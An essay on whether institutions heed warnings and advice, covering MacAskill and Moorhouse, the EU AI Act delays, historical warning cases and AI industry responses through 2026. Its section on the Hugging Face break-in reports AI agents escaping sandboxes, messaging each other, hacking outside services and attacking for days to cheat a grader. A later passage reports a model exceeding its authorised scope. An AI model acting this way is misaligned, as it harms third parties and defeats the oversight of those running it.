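MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some dangers will arrive before the AI that could deal with them. For example, plotters might use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company. Asking a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power would not help, because the plotters would control it.

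Some opportunities to act will also have passed by then. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Whatever governments agree now may therefore still apply when AI makes it profitable to mine asteroids.

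Many preparations need time more than intelligence. Negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a bad chief executive takes years. If technology moved ten times faster while legislatures kept their usual pace, technology would change as much during an 18-month legislative process as it now does in 15 years.

The last of their arguments concerns bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. Each values a share $s$ of the world's resources at $\sqrt{s}$, so that going from nothing to a fifth matters more than going from four-fifths to everything. If each has a 50% chance of winning, the race is worth

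$$0.5\times\sqrt{1}+0.5\times\sqrt{0}=0.5$$

to each of them. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20%, it is worth

$$0.5\times\sqrt{0.8}+0.5\times\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.67.$$

Both countries should sign. But once one has won, it gets 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by sharing, so it no longer has any reason to agree.

Whether the countries reach a deal also depends on how likely each thinks it is to win. With these numbers, a country will refuse if it puts its chances above about 81%. At 90%, for example, it values the race at 0.9 and the agreement at only 0.85. If both countries are overconfident, a trusted AI forecaster could make a deal possible by telling them that the race is even. But the AI would prevent a deal if it correctly told one country that it was almost certain to win. Even a signed agreement would achieve little without some way to make the winner keep it.

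The argument for waiting is strongest for problems that people can solve by thinking alone. A finance ministry could reasonably leave the details of a robot tax to a better AI. It would be riskier to delay collecting the data that AI will need, or getting parliament used to the idea that it may have to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similarly mixed conclusion, and see limited value in preparing now for technologies that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology.

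Early work may determine whether anyone can ask the later AI for help. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If procurement rules still keep good AI advisers out of a ministry when a crisis begins, their intelligence won't matter much.

Both sides of this dispute assume that developers have a decent chance of aligning superintelligence. Anyone who thinks developers will probably fail has little reason to leave problems to superintelligence or to prepare for a world that depends on it, and would see restraint as the obvious remedy.

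### Protective uses first

People may also be able to change the order in which AI abilities arrive. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up uses of AI that reduce danger, so they are ready before uses that create danger. Their examples include forecasting, safety research, detecting new pathogens, and tools for negotiating and verifying agreements.

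Getting a remedy ready a few months sooner can be enough. Suppose AI will make it easy to design a dangerous virus in month 24, and a system for screening DNA orders will be ready in month 26. Bringing the system forward by three months would have it ready before the danger arrives. People can speed up a remedy through fairly ordinary work, such as collecting training data, building benchmarks, improving the software around a model, or persuading companies to devote more computing power to the problem. The agents in Chen's study could fix only the problems they could measure, which shows how much a benchmark can help.

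This proposal is attractive because one organisation can often act alone. A company can build a better screening tool without its rivals' permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require all of them to agree. In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that around 30% of people working to reduce existential risk should focus on this.

Speeding up work on protective tools has limits. Companies will build the most profitable ones soon anyway, so extra effort may bring those forward by only weeks or months. Some protective tools are also dangerous if misused, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help a small clique hold on to power. Finally, a screening system protects nobody until the companies that make DNA use it.

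### Lead time

The lead time is the time between usable advice and the harm that people want to prevent. Suppose a danger will arrive in month 24, an AI gives usable advice in month 15, and carrying out the advice takes 18 months. The lead time is nine months, half of what the response needs. In general,

$$\text{months late}=t_{\text{advice}}+\text{response time}-t_{\text{danger}},$$

which here is $15+18-24=9$.

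If the advice comes six months earlier, in month 9, the response is ready in month 27, still three months late. Earlier advice alone would solve the problem only if the AI gave it by month 6, when the evidence might be too weak to persuade anyone. Developers could also delay the dangerous system by nine months, which would make the original advice just early enough.

Governments can also start before they know exactly what the advice will be. Suppose 10 of the 18 months go to work that almost any response would need, such as hiring inspectors and giving them legal powers. If the government finishes that work before the advice arrives in month 15, only eight months of work remain. The response is then ready in month 23, one month before the danger.

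In practice, nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to come at any point between month 12 and month 36. A response that is ready in month 33 then has a 12.5% chance of being in time, while one that is ready in month 27 has a 37.5% chance. Getting the advice six months earlier triples the chance of success here, although it made no difference when the danger was certain to come in month 24.

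### The EU's postponed rules

Eighteen months would be quick for a major law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in 2021, and the final version appeared in July 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, it will not take full effect until 2028.

The Act's most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. Those duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, more than six years after the Act was proposed. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028.

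The EU passed the rules before anyone had finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to follow them. Some national authorities were also behind schedule. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, but that it came into force only on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

Slow administration may not fully explain the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who announced the proposal, said that the EU was not backing down from its rules and only wanted the standards and guidelines to be ready first. But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for looser rules. An AI that warned the Commission in 2023 about the missing standards might have helped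 with the standards, but probably not with the lobbying.

The delay will have lasting effects. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. But the EU chose fixed dates this time, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

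The AI Act is an imperfect guide to how governments would respond to a catastrophe. Most of the postponed duties concern everyday harms such as unfair hiring, and governments can move much faster in an emergency. Other parts of the Act took effect sooner, including the bans on social scoring and manipulative AI, which have applied since February 2025. AI could also speed up some of the work, perhaps by drafting a technical standard in an afternoon, but companies and regulators would still have to agree on the draft and each country would have to hire enforcement staff.

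## Do institutions act on warnings and advice?

The warning-response gap is an institution's failure to act on a warning it has received. For example, a health ministry might read that hospitals will run out of masks in an epidemic and then order none. The idea comes from research on preventing wars. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) starts from the common view that prevention has little chance without an early warning, and examines why governments that do get one can still miss their opportunity.

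A book on intelligence agencies discussed in the CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) similarly distinguishes cases in which an agency fails to detect or report a threat from cases in which policymakers hear the warning and don't act. Henry Kissinger reportedly said, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Better AI forecasters would mostly help with detection. They would help with inaction only if policymakers found them more convincing than human analysts.

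US intelligence agencies predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and its likely timing, and released an unusual amount of what they knew. The director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. A writer in The Cipher Brief who experienced the run-up argues that the policy response still wasn't as clear or urgent as the warning. That judgement depends partly on what the United States could have done, since deterring a nuclear power is much harder than buying masks for a pandemic.

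In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) blamed major intelligence failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", rather than on analysts who miss relevant data. He doubted that reforms such as appointing a devil's advocate would fix this, because leaders have too little time for them or because they create new problems. An AI adviser is partly a better analytic procedure, and according to a CIA review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts is particularly critical of people who think such procedures can prevent these failures.

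### Why ignoring warnings is tempting

Ignoring a warning usually does no harm. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. He reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." At one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but he failed to predict either world war.

An institution that wants to do better has to accept many false alarms. If an evacuation costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, officials should order it whenever the probability of disaster, $p$, satisfies

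$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

An evacuation that costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%. But when the chance is only just above 10%, about nine in ten evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. There is a 73% chance that the first three will all be unnecessary, and by then officials may have stopped listening to the warnings.

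The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he couldn't sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* presents a mathematical model of this dilemma, inspired by the World Health Organization's difficulty in alerting countries to pandemics. An agency that warns today may get a response, but it risks the reputation it will need next time.

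An AI adviser could ease the problem by stating probabilities and publishing how accurate its past forecasts were, because three years without a disaster don't refute three annual forecasts of a 10% chance. But it could also make the problem worse, because a system that produces a forecast for a few dollars can produce thousands of warnings a week, and nobody will read them all. Betts recalled that even as a junior staff member at the US National Security Council, he never had time to read every relevant intelligence analysis.

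### Who gets a hearing?

Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat the gap between warnings and responses as a problem of persuasion, and study why policymakers believe some warnings about violent conflict and not others. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) explains part of the difficulty. Experts rarely give warnings, but ministers get them from all sides, usually along with a request for money, so ministers learn to look for the interest behind a warning before they look at the evidence.

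Drawing on cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, Meyer finds that the most effective warners tended to be people decision-makers already knew and trusted. They also tended to have a good professional record, understand the decision-maker's agenda, share the same broad political outlook, and take professional risks to be heard. One of the most successful warnings explained how a distant conflict would trouble evangelical Christians at home and might lead to lost votes.

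An AI could have an excellent record, and it could learn a minister's agenda from her speeches. It would be more troubling for the AI to share her political outlook, because an adviser that adopts each client's politics is close to flattering them. Taking a professional risk would be harder still for an AI. When the official Mukesh Kapila warned about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004, listeners could tell that he was endangering his career. An AI has no career, so it risks no more by giving an alarming warning than a reassuring one.

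Meyer also advises warners to say what the recipient can do today. Imperial College's model of COVID-19 seems to have impressed the British government partly because it showed how deaths might change under each policy being considered. But warners can lose credibility by proposing something that politicians consider unthinkable, as British officials at first considered a lockdown. An AI whose best advice is to abandon a profitable system would face the same risk.

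Meyer also wants experts to spell out the consequences, but the evidence supports this less well. PreventionWeb's *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* summarises a field experiment that compared ordinary storm warnings with ones that also described the likely damage. The descriptions didn't lead more people to change their behaviour, but a shorter interval before the storm did. Fear of something imminent seems to have moved people more than information. If institutions behave the same way, they will most easily ignore warnings that come early enough for a slow response.

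### Four warnings

Four well-known cases differ in almost everything that could matter.

| Case | Warning | Recipients | Time before the harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Cold could stop the booster rockets' rubber seals from working | Managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol | Six months for the general fault, one night for the cold | They launched |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | A flu pandemic would expose shortages and confusion | US federal and state officials | About two months | They fixed few of the problems |
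| Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | A huge eruption was likely | Philippine officials and US commanders | About two months, with the most urgent alerts in the last week | They evacuated tens of thousands of people |
| Ozone layer, 1974 | Chemicals called CFCs would destroy ozone | Governments and manufacturers | Decades before most of the expected harm | They agreed a treaty in 1987 |

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a seal failure could kill a shuttle crew. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, he and his colleagues recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected, and a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its recommendation. *Challenger* took off at about 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven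 people aboard. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch hadn't heard about the engineers' objection.

The engineers were right, but they argued their case poorly. They showed seal damage on both warm and cold flights, which made temperature look unimportant. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern much clearer, because seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights and on only three of roughly twenty warmer ones. An AI analyst could have produced that comparison in seconds. It might have changed the outcome, although the same managers would still have decided whether to act on it.

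Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises in which American officials rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 people in the United States. A draft report in October 2019 described too little money, trouble obtaining medical equipment, and uncertainty about which agency was in charge. COVID-19 appeared about two months later. The government had already ordered an effort to modernise flu vaccine production in September, but many of the other problems reappeared in the spring. Two months was too short to stockpile many masks, but long enough to decide who was in charge. Each agency can reasonably expect another to act first when a report criticises a dozen of them at once.

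At Pinatubo, scientists from the Philippines and the United States used five alert levels that officials had seen in advance. They also showed officials a video of what eruptions do to people and towns, because the volcano had been quiet for about 500 years. US commanders evacuated Clark Air Base on 10 June, five days before the main eruption. Hundreds of people still died, many when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but the US Geological Survey estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives.

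The ozone warning took much longer to work. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in 1974, and manufacturers disputed it for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. In 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, before researchers had established that CFCs caused the hole. Later amendments to the agreement phased these chemicals out.

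Officials had about two months' warning of both Pinatubo and the pandemic, so more time doesn't explain the successes. At Pinatubo, there were visible steam and earthquakes, a few people could order an evacuation, and everyone understood the response. The ozone negotiators had a hole they could show on a map and a remedy that the leading manufacturer could accept. A warning that an AI model might deceive its developer next year has few of these advantages. But the four cases differ in too many ways to establish which differences mattered.

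### The cases nobody remembers

Famous cases also give a distorted picture because people choose them after they know what happened. A ministry might receive 1,000 warnings, of which ten are correct, and act on six of the correct ones and 50 of the false ones. If its action prevents the harm, historians will find four disasters that followed ignored warnings, which make the ministry look negligent, and 56 occasions when it spent money and nothing happened, which make it look alarmist. They will probably never hear about the 940 false warnings that it sensibly ignored.

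Betts cites the same problem in military intelligence. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the successful warning looks like a mistake. Pinatubo is unusual because an evacuation doesn't stop an eruption, so everyone could see that the scientists had been right.

Hindsight also makes past warnings look better than they were. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, notes that many of the early warnings of genocide in Rwanda prove on closer examination to be vague or not credible, although writers often describe them as plentiful and excellent. He also points out that nobody knows whether governments underreact more often than they overreact. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the World Health Organization predicted the spread correctly but was slow to recognise and communicate that the virus was no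 more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted. When COVID-19 arrived, many people in Britain still remembered the accusations of overreaction.

Meyer worries that advice to warn more and act earlier could cause expensive overreactions, followed by paralysis when there are more warnings than governments can handle. So heeding more warnings isn't always an improvement, because institutions need to heed the right ones. Researchers have to choose their cases before they know the outcome if they want to find out how often institutions do that.

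### Mayors and tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

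After seeing a result, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of the officials didn't move theirs at all. The officials showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already believed. They gave larger studies more weight, but apparently much less extra weight than the difference in size justified. An AI that reports 10,000 simulations therefore probably wouldn't be 100 times as persuasive as one that reports 100.

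The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute presentation on letters that remind people to pay their taxes and the studies showing that these letters worked. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and estimated that attending had raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%.

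That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. If the estimate is right, attending changed the policy of roughly one in seven municipalities that wouldn't otherwise have sent reminders. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, 100 invitations produced only about four extra adoptions. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

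The experiment supports the advice argument, because the mayors wanted information and some acted on it. But the researchers chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and because they brought in money that the mayors wanted.

### Cities that ignored their own results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the changes and had cleared any political obstacles beforehand, so the cities had less excuse to ignore the results than they would have had with a study from another country.

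The cities later used the tested changes in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. The cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of the others, including four of the 16 that had shown no benefit or done harm. DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked 118 researchers and practitioners to predict these figures. The forecasters expected cities to adopt 47% of the clear successes and 11% of the failures.

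With only 73 trials, the study can't rule out that strong evidence raises adoption by 20 percentage points or more. Cities adopted 38% of the changes in the top third by size of effect, compared with 17% in the bottom third, but this difference could be due to chance. The study gives much firmer evidence that cities were more likely to adopt changes to letters they already sent. They kept the new version of an existing letter 67% of the time, compared with 12% for letters that the trial introduced.

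DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap to organisational inertia. An office that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and that person can paste in better wording. After a trial with a new letter, nobody has that job, and most of the cities that dropped the new letters sent nothing at all. Cost doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because the gap also appeared within the same city.

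The researchers then surveyed city employees about what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees put a high value on getting decision-makers to prioritize these changes, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. Because the cities failed to adopt some successful changes, they got about a third of the available benefit, an average improvement of 0.89 percentage points instead of 2.70.

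The following figures, which DellaVigna and colleagues collected from earlier research, give little evidence that companies do better, even though companies lose money by ignoring good advice. The studies measured adoption in different ways, so the range matters more than the order.

| Setting | What organisations could adopt | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sites of a US car rental company | Prices that vary with the age of the car | 0% |
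| 132 football manufacturers in Pakistan | A more efficient production method | 14% |
| 41 development projects with US funding | Expansion to more than a million people | 24% |
| 30 US cities | Changes to letters and emails | 27% |
| 28 textile plants in India | Standard management practices, nine years after consultants introduced them | 46% |
| Chinese ministries testing 633 policies | National use after regional trials | 54% |

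### What voters reward

Besides inertia, governments can have little electoral incentive to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage.

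On these figures, a president who spends $100 million on flood defences prevents about $1.5 billion of damage, much of it perhaps under a successor, but gains no votes. A president who waits can win votes by giving relief money to the flooded towns. With an accurate AI forecast, the president would know more about the flood but have the same incentives. It might help if voters also saw the forecast, because they could then blame a president who ignored it.

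Other researchers dispute that voters are so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, concludes that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, since people may sincerely favour flood defences and still not think about them when they vote, especially if the defences work. But if legislators have simply misjudged their voters, an AI adviser could correct that mistake with little effort.

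### Do people trust advice from machines?

People can reject good advice from a machine because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. A forecaster that is wrong 10% of the time will eventually make a mistake that its users see, and they could then reject its advice despite its very good record.

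Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. This is worrying because governments would probably ask such professionals to judge an AI's warning about a catastrophe.

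*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether officials follow algorithms too readily, using three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it agreed with stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them careful.

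Managers who ask a chatbot for advice don't necessarily make better decisions. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse. Today's systems forecast much better than that one, but the executives' extra confidence was largely unrelated to accuracy.

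Using good advice also takes some skill. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. If governments are similar, AI advice will most help those that are already competent.

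### Can AI persuade people to listen?

If institutions fail to act on warnings because the warnings don't persuade them, AI might be unusually good at getting them to act. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

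Giving money to a stranger's cause is a sacrifice, so a donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion in a survey. But a donor can decide alone and immediately, while a minister who finds an AI convincing still has to convince a cabinet, whose members may have consulted their own AIs. Companies that would lose money can also use equally persuasive systems to argue against the minister.

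In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Training an AI to give more persuasive warnings might therefore make those warnings less accurate. If an AI can make a false warning as convincing as a true one, a sensible minister will start to give both less weight.

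### From tax letters to giving up an advantage

None of these experiments required anyone to give up much. The mayors gave up 45 minutes, and the cities only had to keep using a letter they had already written. A company that shelved its best model on an AI's advice could lose billions of dollars and its lead over its rivals, and the executives who made that decision could lose their jobs. No experiment has measured how often people follow advice like that, so neither the 27% nor the ten-point increase can serve as the probability that someone will heed an AI's warning about a catastrophe.

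The true figure could be higher. City employees wanted decision-makers to make the changes a priority, and a credible warning that a product might kill people would get more of a chief executive's attention than a parking notice would. Fear of imminent harm also seems to make people act. Greenblatt expects powerful people to listen because they want to keep their power, and a warning that they are about to lose it appeals to that motive.

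But large sacrifices meet organised opposition as well as inertia. Nobody lobbied against the tax letters, whereas CFC manufacturers fought the ozone warning and softened once they expected to have substitutes to sell. Delaying *Challenger*'s launch would have been a far smaller sacrifice than abandoning a leading AI model, yet the managers still demanded proof that it was unsafe to fly rather than proof that it was safe. People also have stronger reasons to find fault with evidence when the stakes are high, so a board may not read evidence about its main product as even-handedly as mayors read evidence about nursery programmes.

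Institutions can improve their chances of acting on a warning by deciding in advance how they will respond. Inertia kept cities from adopting most of the new letters, but it also helped them keep their improvements to old ones. Pinatubo's alert levels gave officials a procedure to follow when the volcano became dangerous. A developer could similarly require every release to wait until a named person has answered the AI adviser's objections in writing. A warning would then delay the release unless that person overrode it, and it would be clear who had made the decision.

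## What have warnings about AI changed so far?

AI developers have had to decide whether to give up time and money because of warnings about their own products, so their record is a better guide than tax letters to how people would respond to warnings of catastrophe. The warnings included forecasts by people, developers' statements about their own models, test results, and incidents in which an AI system did something harmful. Between March 2023 and December 2026, incidents and test results led companies to stop training runs and hold back a model. Forecasts led to summits, institutes and some reporting laws, but no leading developer paused because of one.

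### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused in response, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

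In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it was easy for them to sign because it required nothing of their companies.

Governments did more. In July 2023, seven American AI developers promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models before release. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain founded an institute to test AI models and hosted a summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in 2025.

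State laws took longer. California's governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. The California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, which takes effect in January 2027. Both states acted before the break-ins of 2026, so forecasts can lead to binding rules. But neither law limits how powerful a model a company may train.

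Executives' own forecasts haven't held their companies back much either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can think the technology is very dangerous and keep developing it without hypocrisy if it also believes that stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead.

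### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and weren't supposed to use the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did both by exploiting a shared service for installing software. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services.

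Most of the agents already had the right answer, but in many cases they kept attacking for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

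The leaders who handled the crash hadn't known about the message board or understood what the messages meant. As with *Challenger*, the warning hadn't reached the people making the final decision. A better forecaster might not have helped OpenAI, since one of its teams had already seen the agents misbehaving. A rule requiring staff to report such observations directly to whoever could stop the tests might have helped more.

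### The pauses

OpenAI responded quickly once it understood what had happened. It stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when the paper appeared on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

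Besides the incident, the slowdown was partly due to early test evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might cross the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

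Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision is closer than the pauses to the evidence needed to show that people would act on an AI's advice, because the company acted before the model reached the public.

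### What were companies willing to give up?

One explanation for this record is that companies act alone only when the setback is temporary. The pauses fit this explanation well, because they lasted days or weeks. Anthropic's February policy fits too, because it withdrew a promise that could have stopped the company's work for much longer. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also fits. It called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, but neither company promised to slow down by itself.

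But OpenAI's new monitoring is an ongoing expense. The company estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If half of a company's model use needed such monitoring, the computing bill for running its models would rise by 10% for as long as the rule lasted. A two-week pause takes up only about 4% of one year, so the monitoring could easily become the larger sacrifice.

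The shelved model is also hard to judge, because nobody had announced when the delay would end. The cost to OpenAI was limited, though, because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and still had a leading model to sell.

A better explanation may be that companies will make sacrifices for safety, sometimes indefinitely, as long as they can stay competitive. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to act. The July agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and customers won't want a model that might attack their suppliers. These episodes support Greenblatt's view that self-interest makes people listen, but they don't show that a company would give up its lead to prevent harm that fell mainly on others. The episodes also come from only two companies over a few months.

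### Promises and bills in Washington

On 29 September, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

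By December, the companies that signed the AI accord had set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. Outside audits could be useful if the auditors can see the raw logs and publish what they find. However, the accord has no penalty for missing a deadline.

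A federal task force that Trump announced in October also has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due in early February.

Congress has written bills but hasn't passed a frontier AI safety law. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three stronger proposals were circulating by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, which is much closer to what the 2023 letter asked for.

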